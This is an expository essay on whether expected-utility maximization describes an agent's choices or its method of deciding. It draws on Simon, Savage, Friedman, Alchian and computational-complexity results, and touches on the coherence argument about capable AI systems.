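# Expected-utility maximization: a description of behavior or a way of deciding?

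## Two meanings of rationality and what the utility theorems say

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and decision theory. In it, each possible outcome has a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

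Expected-utility theory can be read as a description of behavior or as a way of deciding. On the first reading, the agent's choices form the same pattern as a maximizer's, whatever process produces them. On the second, the agent calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest. The difference hardly matters for an agent choosing between two lottery tickets, but it matters a good deal when there are billions of options and no computer could rank them in time. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because a well-known argument concludes that highly capable AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers, and critics have replied that nothing could do the calculations.

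### Simon's distinction

The usual names for the two standards come from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976), he argued that economists and psychologists had been using "rationality" to mean different things. Economists meant substantive rationality, which requires behavior to be appropriate to given goals under given conditions and constraints. Psychologists mostly meant procedural rationality, which requires behavior to result from appropriate deliberation.

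An observer can judge substantive rationality from the agent's goals and environment alone. To judge procedural rationality, the observer must also know how the agent arrived at its choice. A choice can be rational in one sense and not the other. A lucky guess may be the right act, and a careful reasoner with only ten minutes to think may reach the wrong one.

Simon illustrated substantive rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet. We know the price and composition of every food on sale. The diet must supply minimum amounts of certain proteins, vitamins and minerals, and its calories must fall between a lower and an upper limit. This is a linear program, which mathematicians have good general methods for solving, and it has one right answer (ties aside). By the substantive standard, a shopper who finds the cheapest basket by luck does as well as a nutritionist who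 computes it. Procedural rationality concerns the method used to choose the basket.

His other example was the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list. Here too a best answer exists, and since the number of possible tours is finite, anyone who measured them all would find it. But the number of tours grows rapidly as cities are added. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips. With 25 cities, a machine that measured a billion tours a second would need almost ten million years. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions, and he thought economics should move in that direction.

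He also connected this point to expected utility. He wrote that the norms of statistical decision theory are close relatives of substantive rationality and "make no concessions to computational difficulties". An agent that obeyed them would never choose a second-best option just because it couldn't compute the best one.

### The formula and the axioms

Suppose an option yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₙ. Writing u(x) for the utility of outcome x, the expected utility of the option is

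EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A menu is the set of options open to an agent on one occasion. An expected-utility maximizer chooses an option with the highest EU on the menu.

Why should anyone's preferences have this form? A cautious agent might rank gambles by their worst outcome, and it is not obvious what mistake that agent has made. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by proving a representation theorem: if an agent's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, the agent ranks gambles exactly as an expected-utility maximizer with some utility function would. Textbooks now usually state four axioms.

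- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some chance of A, with C otherwise, that it finds exactly as good as B for sure.
- Independence: an agent that prefers one gamble to another keeps that preference when both become part of a larger gamble, with the same chance in each case of getting some third thing instead.

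An example shows how the axioms produce numbers. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C. Utility has no natural zero or unit, any more than temperature does, so we may set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now offer the agent a choice between B for sure and a gamble on A and C, and raise the chance of A until the agent no longer minds which it gets. Say this happens at a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Then B must have the same utility as the gamble:

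u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That answer commits the agent to many others. It must choose B over a 60% chance of A, and an 80% chance of A over B. Suppose we offer a coin toss that gives B on heads and C on tails. By independence, we can replace B in the coin toss with the 70% gamble that the agent finds equally good. Half of 70% is 35%, so the coin toss must be as good as a 35% chance of A with C otherwise.

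The general proof works the same way. It replaces each outcome with an equally good gamble between the best outcome and the worst, then adds up the resulting chances of getting the best. The total is the option's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever option has the larger total.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts, where an act yields some outcome in each possible state of the world. If the agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, it treats rain as more probable. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage needed events that the agent regards as equally likely. Suppose a coin is tossed twice and the agent does not care which of the four possible results wins it the prize.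 Each result then has probability 1/4 for this agent. If it is also indifferent between winning the prize on rain and winning it on two heads, its probability for rain is 1/4 too. From seven axioms about preferences among acts, Savage obtained a single set of probabilities and a utility function (again up to the choice of zero and unit) such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

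Neither theorem assumes anything about how an agent thinks. Each starts from a pattern of preferences and derives a function that fits it. A lookup table could list every menu and the option to take from it. If its entries match the choices of an agent that multiplies utilities by probabilities, the table has the same utility function as that agent, including the 0.7 for B, although it never multiplies anything. Both are as-if maximizers, meaning that their choices match those of an expected-utility maximizer, whatever happens inside them.

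How the entries got into the table is a separate question. With only 30 options there are more than a billion possible menus, and some person or process had to fill in the row for each one.

### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the time needed to solve it grows with the length of its description, n. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows at most polynomially, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. When n is 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

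For many problems, checking an answer is easy even though nobody knows a fast way to find one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid may take a long time but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The class P consists of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, so their answers are easy to check but there is no fast way to find them.

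A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, so if P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has one. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the largest group of mutual friends in a social network. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, in that either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

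These are statements about the worst case. A problem is intractable if no algorithm is fast on every input, but many inputs may still be easy. The simplex algorithm, which Simon mentioned as a way to solve the diet problem, is quick in practice, yet in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built linear programs on which a standard version of it takes exponentially many steps. Linear programming is still tractable, because Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that a different algorithm always finishes in polynomial time. Simon also thought the number of possible tours would grow too fast for computers "present and prospective", but in 2006 a team that included David Applegate and William Cook found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people today rarely run into a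 problem they cannot solve unless they go looking for one.

If P ≠ NP, a proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that no fast method solves every instance of it, but an agent may still be able to solve the instances it actually meets.

A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm solves it in general, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. The travelling-salesman problem is only intractable, since an algorithm can always solve it given enough time. Simon's complaint was about intractability. Barros points out in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* that Simon did not argue that perfect rationality is logically impossible. He wanted computation to finish in a reasonable time, which is more than a logician would ask.

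### How secure the hardness results are

Most results of this sort are conditional. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow conceded that his field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright, and so had to assume conjectures such as P ≠ NP. He also named bolder assumptions, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. He admitted that nobody could be sure of these but did not expect anyone to disprove them soon.

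Ten years later, AI systems have settled both, in opposite directions. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The exponential-time hypothesis is that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in n. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in n, though possibly faster than any polynomial. Refuting the hypothesis also refutes its strong version.

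Any hardness result that assumed either version has therefore lost its premise. This has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in any computer's memory.

In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post from that week, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that, as a consequence, for a whole range of optimization problems it is NP-hard to get an approximation even slightly better than one of the field's main tools already delivers. Settling for a nearly optimal solution therefore doesn't always avoid the hardness. Simon's move from optimal solutions to good ones helps only where good solutions are easier to find,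 and for these problems they stop being easier to find once "good" is set above a certain level.

P ≠ NP remained unproved in early December 2026. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it a point in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will come. Aaronson now feels that one is near, while Fortnow advised readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

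The timing matters less here than which assumption a result relies on. A result about expected utility that assumes only P ≠ NP is as well supported as it was a year ago, but one that relied on the exponential-time hypothesis needs a new argument.

### Three claims about an agent

With this vocabulary we can separate three things that people may mean when they call an agent an expected-utility maximizer.

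1. The agent's choices fit some utility function. Economists call such choices rationalizable. Nobody needs to know the function in advance.
2. The agent's choices are optimal for a given utility function, one that somebody specified before observing the choices.
3. The agent computes the maximum. It works out the expected utility of its options and selects the largest.

An agent that correctly computes the maximum and acts on the result makes choices that are optimal for the function it used, so its choices fit some function. The converse inferences fail. Choices that fit some function need not be optimal for a particular one, and an agent can make optimal choices without computing expected utilities, as the lookup table does.

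Simon describes an experiment in which people's choices fit some utility function without being optimal for the given one. Subjects see a random sequence of symbols, 70% of them X and 30% of them O, and earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. The best policy is to say X every time, which is right 70% of the time. Almost nobody does this, and the only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists at the Rand Corporation. Subjects look for a pattern instead and end up saying X about 70% of the time, which makes them right on only 58% of their guesses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the given utility function counts correct predictions, these choices are not optimal. But an observer who may pick the function afterwards can easily find one that the choices maximize. Perhaps the subjects like their guesses to resemble the sequence, though one may well doubt that a function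 chosen to fit the choices explains anything.

Simon does not always keep the claims separate in his own terminology. In 1976 he defined substantive rationality as optimal choice for given goals, without mentioning computing. But in a 1997 passage that Barros quotes, Simon describes global rationality as involving a decision maker who "can compute the expected value of utility associated with each alternative" and then picks the highest. Barros treats the two notions as one to keep the terminology uniform, while admitting that this risks some imprecision. The distinction matters here because if no agent can do the computing, then global rationality in the 1997 sense is out of reach, but it takes a further argument to show that optimal choice is out of reach as well.

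The argument about AI needs the same care. It relies on the notion of a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in at least one case and never does worse, judged by the agent's own preferences. The best-known example is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with a sure loss. An agent with circular preferences might pay a little to swap C for B, then pay again to swap B for A, and again to swap A for C, which leaves it with the C it started with and less money.

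The coherence argument is that capable agents will behave like expected-utility maximizers, because agents that do not are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and capable agents will avoid this.

Neither of those two sentences mentions calculation. But if P ≠ NP, there are many problems for which no machine can find the exact maximum in reasonable time. Does this limit weaken the argument's conclusion about how capable AI will behave, or does it only rule out an AI that computes the maximum?

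## The view that the theory describes choices, not calculations

The oldest answer is that expected-utility theory describes only which option an agent chooses from each menu, not how the agent arrives at the choice. On this view, hardness results, which concern algorithms, count only against the claim that an agent computes the maximum.

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took this view in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948). They wanted to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Both purchases lose money on average, but insurance reduces risk and a lottery ticket adds to it. Friedman and Savage showed that a single utility function could account for both, provided that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last at low incomes, more than the last over some middle range, and less again at high incomes. They hypothesized that people choose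 as if they knew the odds and compared expected utilities, without supposing that anyone actually makes the calculation. They held that this hypothesis should be judged only by the accuracy of its predictions.

Their example was an expert billiard player. Suppose we predict his shots by assuming that he knows the equations for the best path of each ball, judges every angle by eye, calculates instantly and hits the ball accordingly. The predictions would probably be excellent, though no player does this. Friedman used the example again in his 1953 essay on the methodology of positive economics. He trusted the hypothesis because a player who could not somehow get nearly the same results would not be an expert. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a volume of commentary that shares the essay's title, describes the essay as the most cited and most controversial methodological writing in twentieth-century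 economics.

Friedman drew the general lesson from falling bodies. In a vacuum, a dropped object falls a distance of ½gt² in time t, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula also works well for a ball dropped from a roof, where the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thought it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero without saying what is being dropped. It is close enough for a ball but not for a feather, and we learn this by timing the fall. He likewise dismissed surveys that asked businessmen how they set their prices, comparing them to asking eighty-year-olds for the secret of long life.

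The assumption of unlimited computing power plays the same role in the theory as the physicist's assumption of a vacuum. A proof that no machine could do the calculations shows that this assumption is false, which Friedman would have granted at the start. To damage the theory, a critic has to find choices that it gets wrong.

I think this is a good reply to anyone who moves straight from "nobody could compute that" to "nobody behaves like that".

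The theory's defenders also have to specify where it holds, since Friedman counted that specification as part of the hypothesis. For example, a law of falling that fails for feathers needs a clause about feathers. Hardness results may help defenders write the corresponding clause for expected utility, because menus on which nobody can find the best option are an obvious place to look for failed predictions.

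### Selection in place of calculation

This view has to explain why choices would come near the maximum if nobody calculates. The billiard player's skill comes from years of practice. For firms, Friedman appealed to selection. A firm may set its prices by habit or at random, but it prospers and grows if its behavior happens to come close to maximizing its returns, and otherwise it tends to lose resources.

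Armen Alchian had made a similar argument three years earlier in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He began with firms that cannot tell which action will be most profitable. One reason he gave was that people cannot solve complex problems with many variables, even when a best answer exists. So he took something like the computational limit as his premise and asked what economists could still predict.

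He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be in a few hours, although no traveler has planned anything. The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman truthfully reports that he does not adjust his workforce when wages go up. Firms that already used less labor for their capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average ratio of labor to capital falls, as the textbook predicts, without any firm having changed its ratio.

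This mechanism needs no calculation by the firms, but it delivers less than maximum profits. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success", Alchian wrote. If the best possible plan would earn a firm 100 a year and the plans in use earn between −10 and 8, selection favors the plan that earns 8. Firms also cannot count on reaching the best plan by small improvements. Alchian compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

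Evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization both claim this paper as support for their views, as *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008) observes. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, take it to show that firms cannot maximize profits but that market selection still lets economists model them as if they did. Modeling firms this way is reasonable for predicting the direction of change, such as the effect of higher wages. It is much less reasonable as a basis for claiming that the surviving firms are at the maximum, and Alchian himself warned that an economist who expected convergence on the ideal action might be "pushing his luck too far". Selection works only on options someone has tried, and if the best option is very hard to find, it may not be one of them. The same caution applies to AI training, which also selects among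 candidates.

### The bird that knows no aerodynamics

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have explicitly used the as-if defense against complexity results. They work in a tradition called rational analysis, which John Anderson founded around 1990 to explain capacities such as memory and categorization. The researcher specifies what a capacity is for, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the optimal behavior and compares it with the data. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that many of the optimal functions derived this way are NP-hard, yet people produce the answers in seconds.

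Chater and Oaksford accept that the calculations are intractable, but reply that birds can fly without understanding aerodynamics or doing its difficult calculations. The optimal function is a tool for the scientist. People need algorithms that work, but they do not need to be able to do the calculations that would show that they work. People may have evolved the behavior or learned it over a long time.

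This view contains an important truth. Finding a good answer and showing that it is the best are different tasks, and the second can be far harder. For example, a heuristic program written by Keld Helsgaun found the record traveling-salesman tour of 85,900 points, but proving that no shorter tour exists took about 136 years of processor time. An agent that followed the tour would be behaving optimally without having done either computation.

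The bird example gives less support than it seems to, because a wing only has to keep the bird in the air well enough for it to feed and breed, and need not be the best possible wing. "Successful algorithms" could likewise mean algorithms that do well enough or algorithms that always find the optimum. The existence of the first kind is easy to explain, but they do not give us optimal choices. We have been given no reason to think that fast algorithms of the second kind exist for an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish five possible meanings of "as if" in these passages and argue that none of them removes the problem.

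### Can anyone check the predictions?

Simon replied to Friedman in a short 1963 comment. He set out the theory of the firm as two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that businessmen want to maximize profits, and that they can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable action. The conclusion is that prices and quantities are at the levels that maximize firms' profits. Friedman argued that the premise about calculation may be false as long as the conclusion is true. Simon objected that nobody had ever observed that the conclusion was true. To check, an economist would have to work out the firm's most profitable position, and economists are no better able to do this than the firm is.

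This objection is strongest where computation is hard. We can solve the linear program for Simon's diet problem and compare the answer with the shopper's basket. But when every known method fails on a problem, we have no answer to compare with the agent's choice, so nobody can directly test the claim that the agent behaves as if it had found the maximum.

Friedman could answer that we should test the theory's other consequences, for example that people buy less of a good when its price goes up. But such tests may show very little about maximization. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random, without maximizing anything, would also buy less on average when the price rises. Suppose each shopper has $100 to divide between apples and bread and picks a division at random. On average they spend $50 on apples, which buys 10 bags at $5 a bag and 5 bags at $10 a bag.

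Simon also disputed the use of idealizations like the vacuum. He regarded unrealistic premises as a necessary evil, tolerable when real conditions are close enough to the ideal ones. A ball falling from a roof meets little air resistance, so the formula for falling in a vacuum is nearly right. Real computers are probably not close to unlimited ones in this sense. If a method has to search 2ⁿ possibilities for n items, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

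Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer made a different complaint in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), aimed mainly at behavioral economics. The field had promised greater psychological realism, but in their view it had mostly kept the as-if method and added parameters to the utility function, for example to represent a dislike of unequal outcomes. Extra parameters help a model fit old data but don't guarantee that it will predict new data, and they complained that economists too often reported fit without testing predictions. They also wanted researchers to test claims about how people make choices, which economists had used the as-if defense to avoid doing.

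Gigerenzer's favorite example of a process is the way a baseball player catches a high ball. One could say that the player runs as if he had solved the equations for its flight, but a simpler method is to fix his gaze on the ball and adjust his speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The two accounts predict different behavior. A player who had computed the landing point would run straight there and wait, while one who uses the gaze rule arrives at the same time as the ball. Evidence about process can therefore improve predictions of behavior. Friedman's method permits the use of such evidence, since under it economists should prefer whichever hypothesis predicts better. Whether an "as if" hypothesis predicts well has to be tested in each case.

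### What does "utility" refer to?

The argument about method reflects a disagreement about what utilities and probabilities are. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. We explain this by saying that he wanted coffee and believed he could get it at the café but not in the office. Decision theory represents his desire with a utility function and his belief with a probability function. Behaviorists think these functions only redescribe what Franz does or would do, while mentalists think they represent real mental states, as theories in physics represent electrons.

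The behaviorist reading suits the as-if defense well. If utility is a summary of preferences, then the 0.7 we assigned to outcome B earlier means that the agent finds B as good as a 70% chance of A. The agent does not consult the number and has nothing to compute. On the mentalist reading, Franz's beliefs and desires cause his choice, so some process must lead from them to the option he takes. That process need not involve multiplication, but it has to finish in time, so we could learn something about it from complexity results.

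Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviorism in 2008. They held that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. By this standard, economics should not distinguish an agent that calculates from a lookup table that makes the same choices. Dietrich and List object that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how ancient people lived. The available evidence also changes over time, and nothing rules out using verbal reports or physiological measurements to test an economic theory.

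The objection seems right that two theories can imply all the same choices and still differ about something real. But it does not follow that we can tell from people's choices which theory is true.

### Zynda's example

Lyle Zynda gave a neat demonstration of this in 2000. Take two agents deciding between a picnic and a museum. Both assign the picnic a utility of 10 if the day is dry and −5 if it rains, and the museum a utility of 5 either way. Ann is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who gives rain a probability of 0.3. Her totals are

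picnic: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

museum: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.

So Ann chooses the picnic. Bob's degrees of belief do not run from 0 to 1. They run from 1, for what he thinks impossible, to 10, for what he is certain of. Where Ann has probability p, Bob has b = 9p + 1, which gives 7.3 for a dry day and 3.7 for rain. These are not probabilities on any ordinary scale, since they add up to 11 although Bob's certainty is only 10. Bob also uses a different rule. He subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying by the utility:

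picnic: 6.3 × 10 + 2.7 × (−5) = 49.5

museum: 6.3 × 5 + 2.7 × 5 = 45.

Bob also chooses the picnic. Because b − 1 always equals 9p, each of Bob's totals is nine times Ann's. Multiplying every total by nine doesn't change their order, so the two agents will agree on every menu.

We can infer an agent's beliefs from its choices only if we already know its decision rule, and its rule only if we already know its beliefs. If Bob kept his degrees of belief but forgot to subtract 1, the picnic would score 54.5 and the museum 55, so he would go to the museum. Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities because it covers only probabilities combined by the expected-utility rule.

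With b = 9p + 1, Ann and Bob could plausibly differ only in notation, since the formula only stretches and shifts the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two representations are different psychological models and when they are two ways of writing the same one. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use a conversion that is harder to treat as a change of notation, 1/(1 − p) − 2. It turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 into 0, 8 and 98. The order is the same, but the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is now more than eleven times as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.9, though it was smaller before.

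Zynda responded by treating only the order of an agent's beliefs as real. An agent can think rain more likely than snow, but on his account there is no further fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that people can choose between bets instantly when one event seems far more likely than the other, but hesitate when the two seem close. Differences in the strength of beliefs would help explain this, and an account that recognizes only their order cannot use those differences.

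Hesitation is evidence about how an agent decides, so if we allow it, we may be able to tell apart agents who make the same choices. We cannot tell Ann from Bob, or even from the lookup table, by their choices alone.

### What the summary reading gives up

Meacham and Weisberg further argue that representing something in a certain way does not make it so. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller, but it is not one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximizer, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, but they no longer describe what he wants. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that such theorems do not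 show that the probabilities constructed from preferences are the agent's degrees of belief.

A defender of the as-if view can accept all this and say that the view was never a theory of what Holmes wants. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this retreat "gives up the game". If we ask only that an agent's preferences look like a maximizer's, we are asking only that they obey the axioms, which we could have done without a theorem.

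This is not a serious problem for Friedman's purposes. The axioms still rule out many patterns of choice, so the theory can still be wrong, and the theorem lets an economist use a few observed choices to predict many others. But the summary reading loses the theory's power to explain choices. If an option's expected utility merely summarizes the agent's preferences, then saying that Franz went to the café because going had the highest expected utility only means that he went because he preferred to go.

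Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better when we use the theory to describe people, but that the behaviorist reading is indispensable when we use it to say how they ought to choose. This conflicts with the tradition of Friedman, who wanted the behaviorist reading for description. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists and argues that even those who want psychological explanations should interpret preferences behaviorally. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* questions whether the contrast between the two readings is sharp. Dietrich and List identify mental states by the role they play in producing behavior, and the paper argues that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about which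 inputs lead to which outputs.

### Savage's use of the axioms

Savage's interest in the axioms was mainly normative. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) compares them to logic, which can show us that two of our beliefs conflict but does not tell us what to believe about the weather. He wanted to use the axioms in the same way, to check his own decisions for consistency.

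He did so when the French economist Maurice Allais gave him a now famous pair of choices. We can describe each option as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

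Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. No utility function fits both preferences. The first requires that

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second requires the opposite. The table shows why. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so they give no reason to prefer either. On the remaining eleven tickets, the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. When Savage saw this, he asked himself which he preferred on those eleven tickets alone. He found that it was the sure $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

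The summary reading can support most of this. Savage found a conflict among his preferences, and he did not need to look up a utility or calculate an expected one to remove it. Until then, no utility function fitted his preferences, so he had none to maximize. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* allows that a theory in which utility only measures preference can guide an agent in this way, but only to a certain extent.

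One limit is that the axioms did not determine which preference Savage should change. He could have restored consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1. A further preference, about the eleven tickets, settled the matter. A more serious limit appears in an example from Meacham and Weisberg. Jones would get the most expected utility from drinking the fine whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences are those of some consistent puritan, he violates none of the axioms. We can say that Jones is failing to get what he wants only if his wants are separate from his preferences, and the summary reading does not provide separate wants.

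Savage also knew that nobody could apply his theory to everything at once. Taken to its extreme, it would require each person to choose a single plan for their whole life, covering every contingency. He called this ridiculous, and thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He advised applying the axioms to small, isolated decisions, but admitted he had no rule for picking them out. An agent that follows this advice can correct the conflicts it notices among its preferences, as Savage did with Allais's gambles, but preferences it never compares may still conflict.

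## The view that hardness limits behavior itself

Computer scientists prove hardness results about mathematical functions, which are rules that pair every input with an output. If P ≠ NP and a function is NP-hard, every procedure that always gives the right output is slow on some inputs. An agent's behavior is also a function, because it pairs each menu with a choice. So if choosing the best option is NP-hard, no agent can do it quickly on every menu, whether or not it calculates expected utilities. This is an objection to the as-if defense, which treats hardness results as facts about calculation.

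### A shopper who always buys the best bundle

Suppose six goods cost $3, $34, $4, $12, $5 and $2, and a shopper gets as much utility from each good as it costs in dollars. She has $9 and can buy at most one of each. Nothing is uncertain, so maximizing expected utility means buying a bundle with the highest total utility, which means spending as much of the $9 as possible. She can spend all of it on either the $4 and $5 goods or the $2, $3 and $4 goods. With $13, the most she can spend is $12, because no combination of these prices adds up to $13.

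We can use this shopper's purchases to find out whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to exactly 13. If we offer her goods at those prices and a budget of $13, her bill will come to $13 if some of them do and less if none do. For arbitrary lists and targets, this question is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Writing the price tags and reading the bill take very little time, so a shopper who quickly found the best bundle for every list and every budget would give us a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. If P ≠ NP, no such shopper can exist.

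The proof applies however she decides, whether she is a person, an animal or a robot. But it concerns her choices from all possible menus, so it does not show that she fails to maximize when she has $9 and buys the $4 and $5 goods.

### Hard beliefs, plans and preferences

Similar results cover most of what an expected-utility maximizer has to do.

- Forming beliefs. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that working out exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating them is NP-hard too.
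- Making plans. An agent that sees only part of its situation needs a plan that covers every sequence of observations it might make. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes everything in NP. With no fixed number of steps, the problem is uncomputable.
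- Doing both at once, without limits. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's definition, from 2000, of an ideal agent. It considers every program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that choosing the best action can be computationally hard even when it doesn't require exact probabilities. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, for example, we need to know only whether the chance of rain is above some threshold. In Liu's model, the agent receives a signal, such as a weather forecast, and knows the program that generated it, but has to work out what the signal indicates. The possible actions, states of the world and utilities are few and fixed. If P ≠ NP, choosing the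 best action after every signal is intractable unless one action is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal.

Settling for less than the best action does not help much either. Say carrying the umbrella gives a utility of 10 in rain and 6 in dry weather, while leaving it at home gives 2 and 10. Someone who always carries it gets at least 60% of the best attainable utility, whatever the forecast. By Liu's second theorem, if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee even slightly more than 60% after every signal from every such program.

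Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, see a further difficulty in the axiom of completeness, which requires a preference between any two options. Ten goods form 1,024 bundles, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 different goods. Comparing every pair of the 1,024 bundles would take 523,776 comparisons. The paper gives a maximum of 102,247,563, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed.

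Even the smaller number is far more than a shopper would want to memorize, but she doesn't need to. The shopper with six goods has complete and transitive preferences, and she can compare any two bundles by adding up two short lists of numbers. Comparing two bundles stays easy as the number of goods grows, but finding the best bundle becomes hard. An intractable choice problem therefore does not show that an agent's preferences are incomplete, though it may show that the agent cannot always act on them.

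### A "false defense"

Bossaerts and colleagues call the as-if reply "a false defense". They argue that if a decision-maker's choices match those of a model whose computations are intractable, then those choices solve an intractable problem. The decision-maker must have solved it somehow, which would mean the problem was not intractable.

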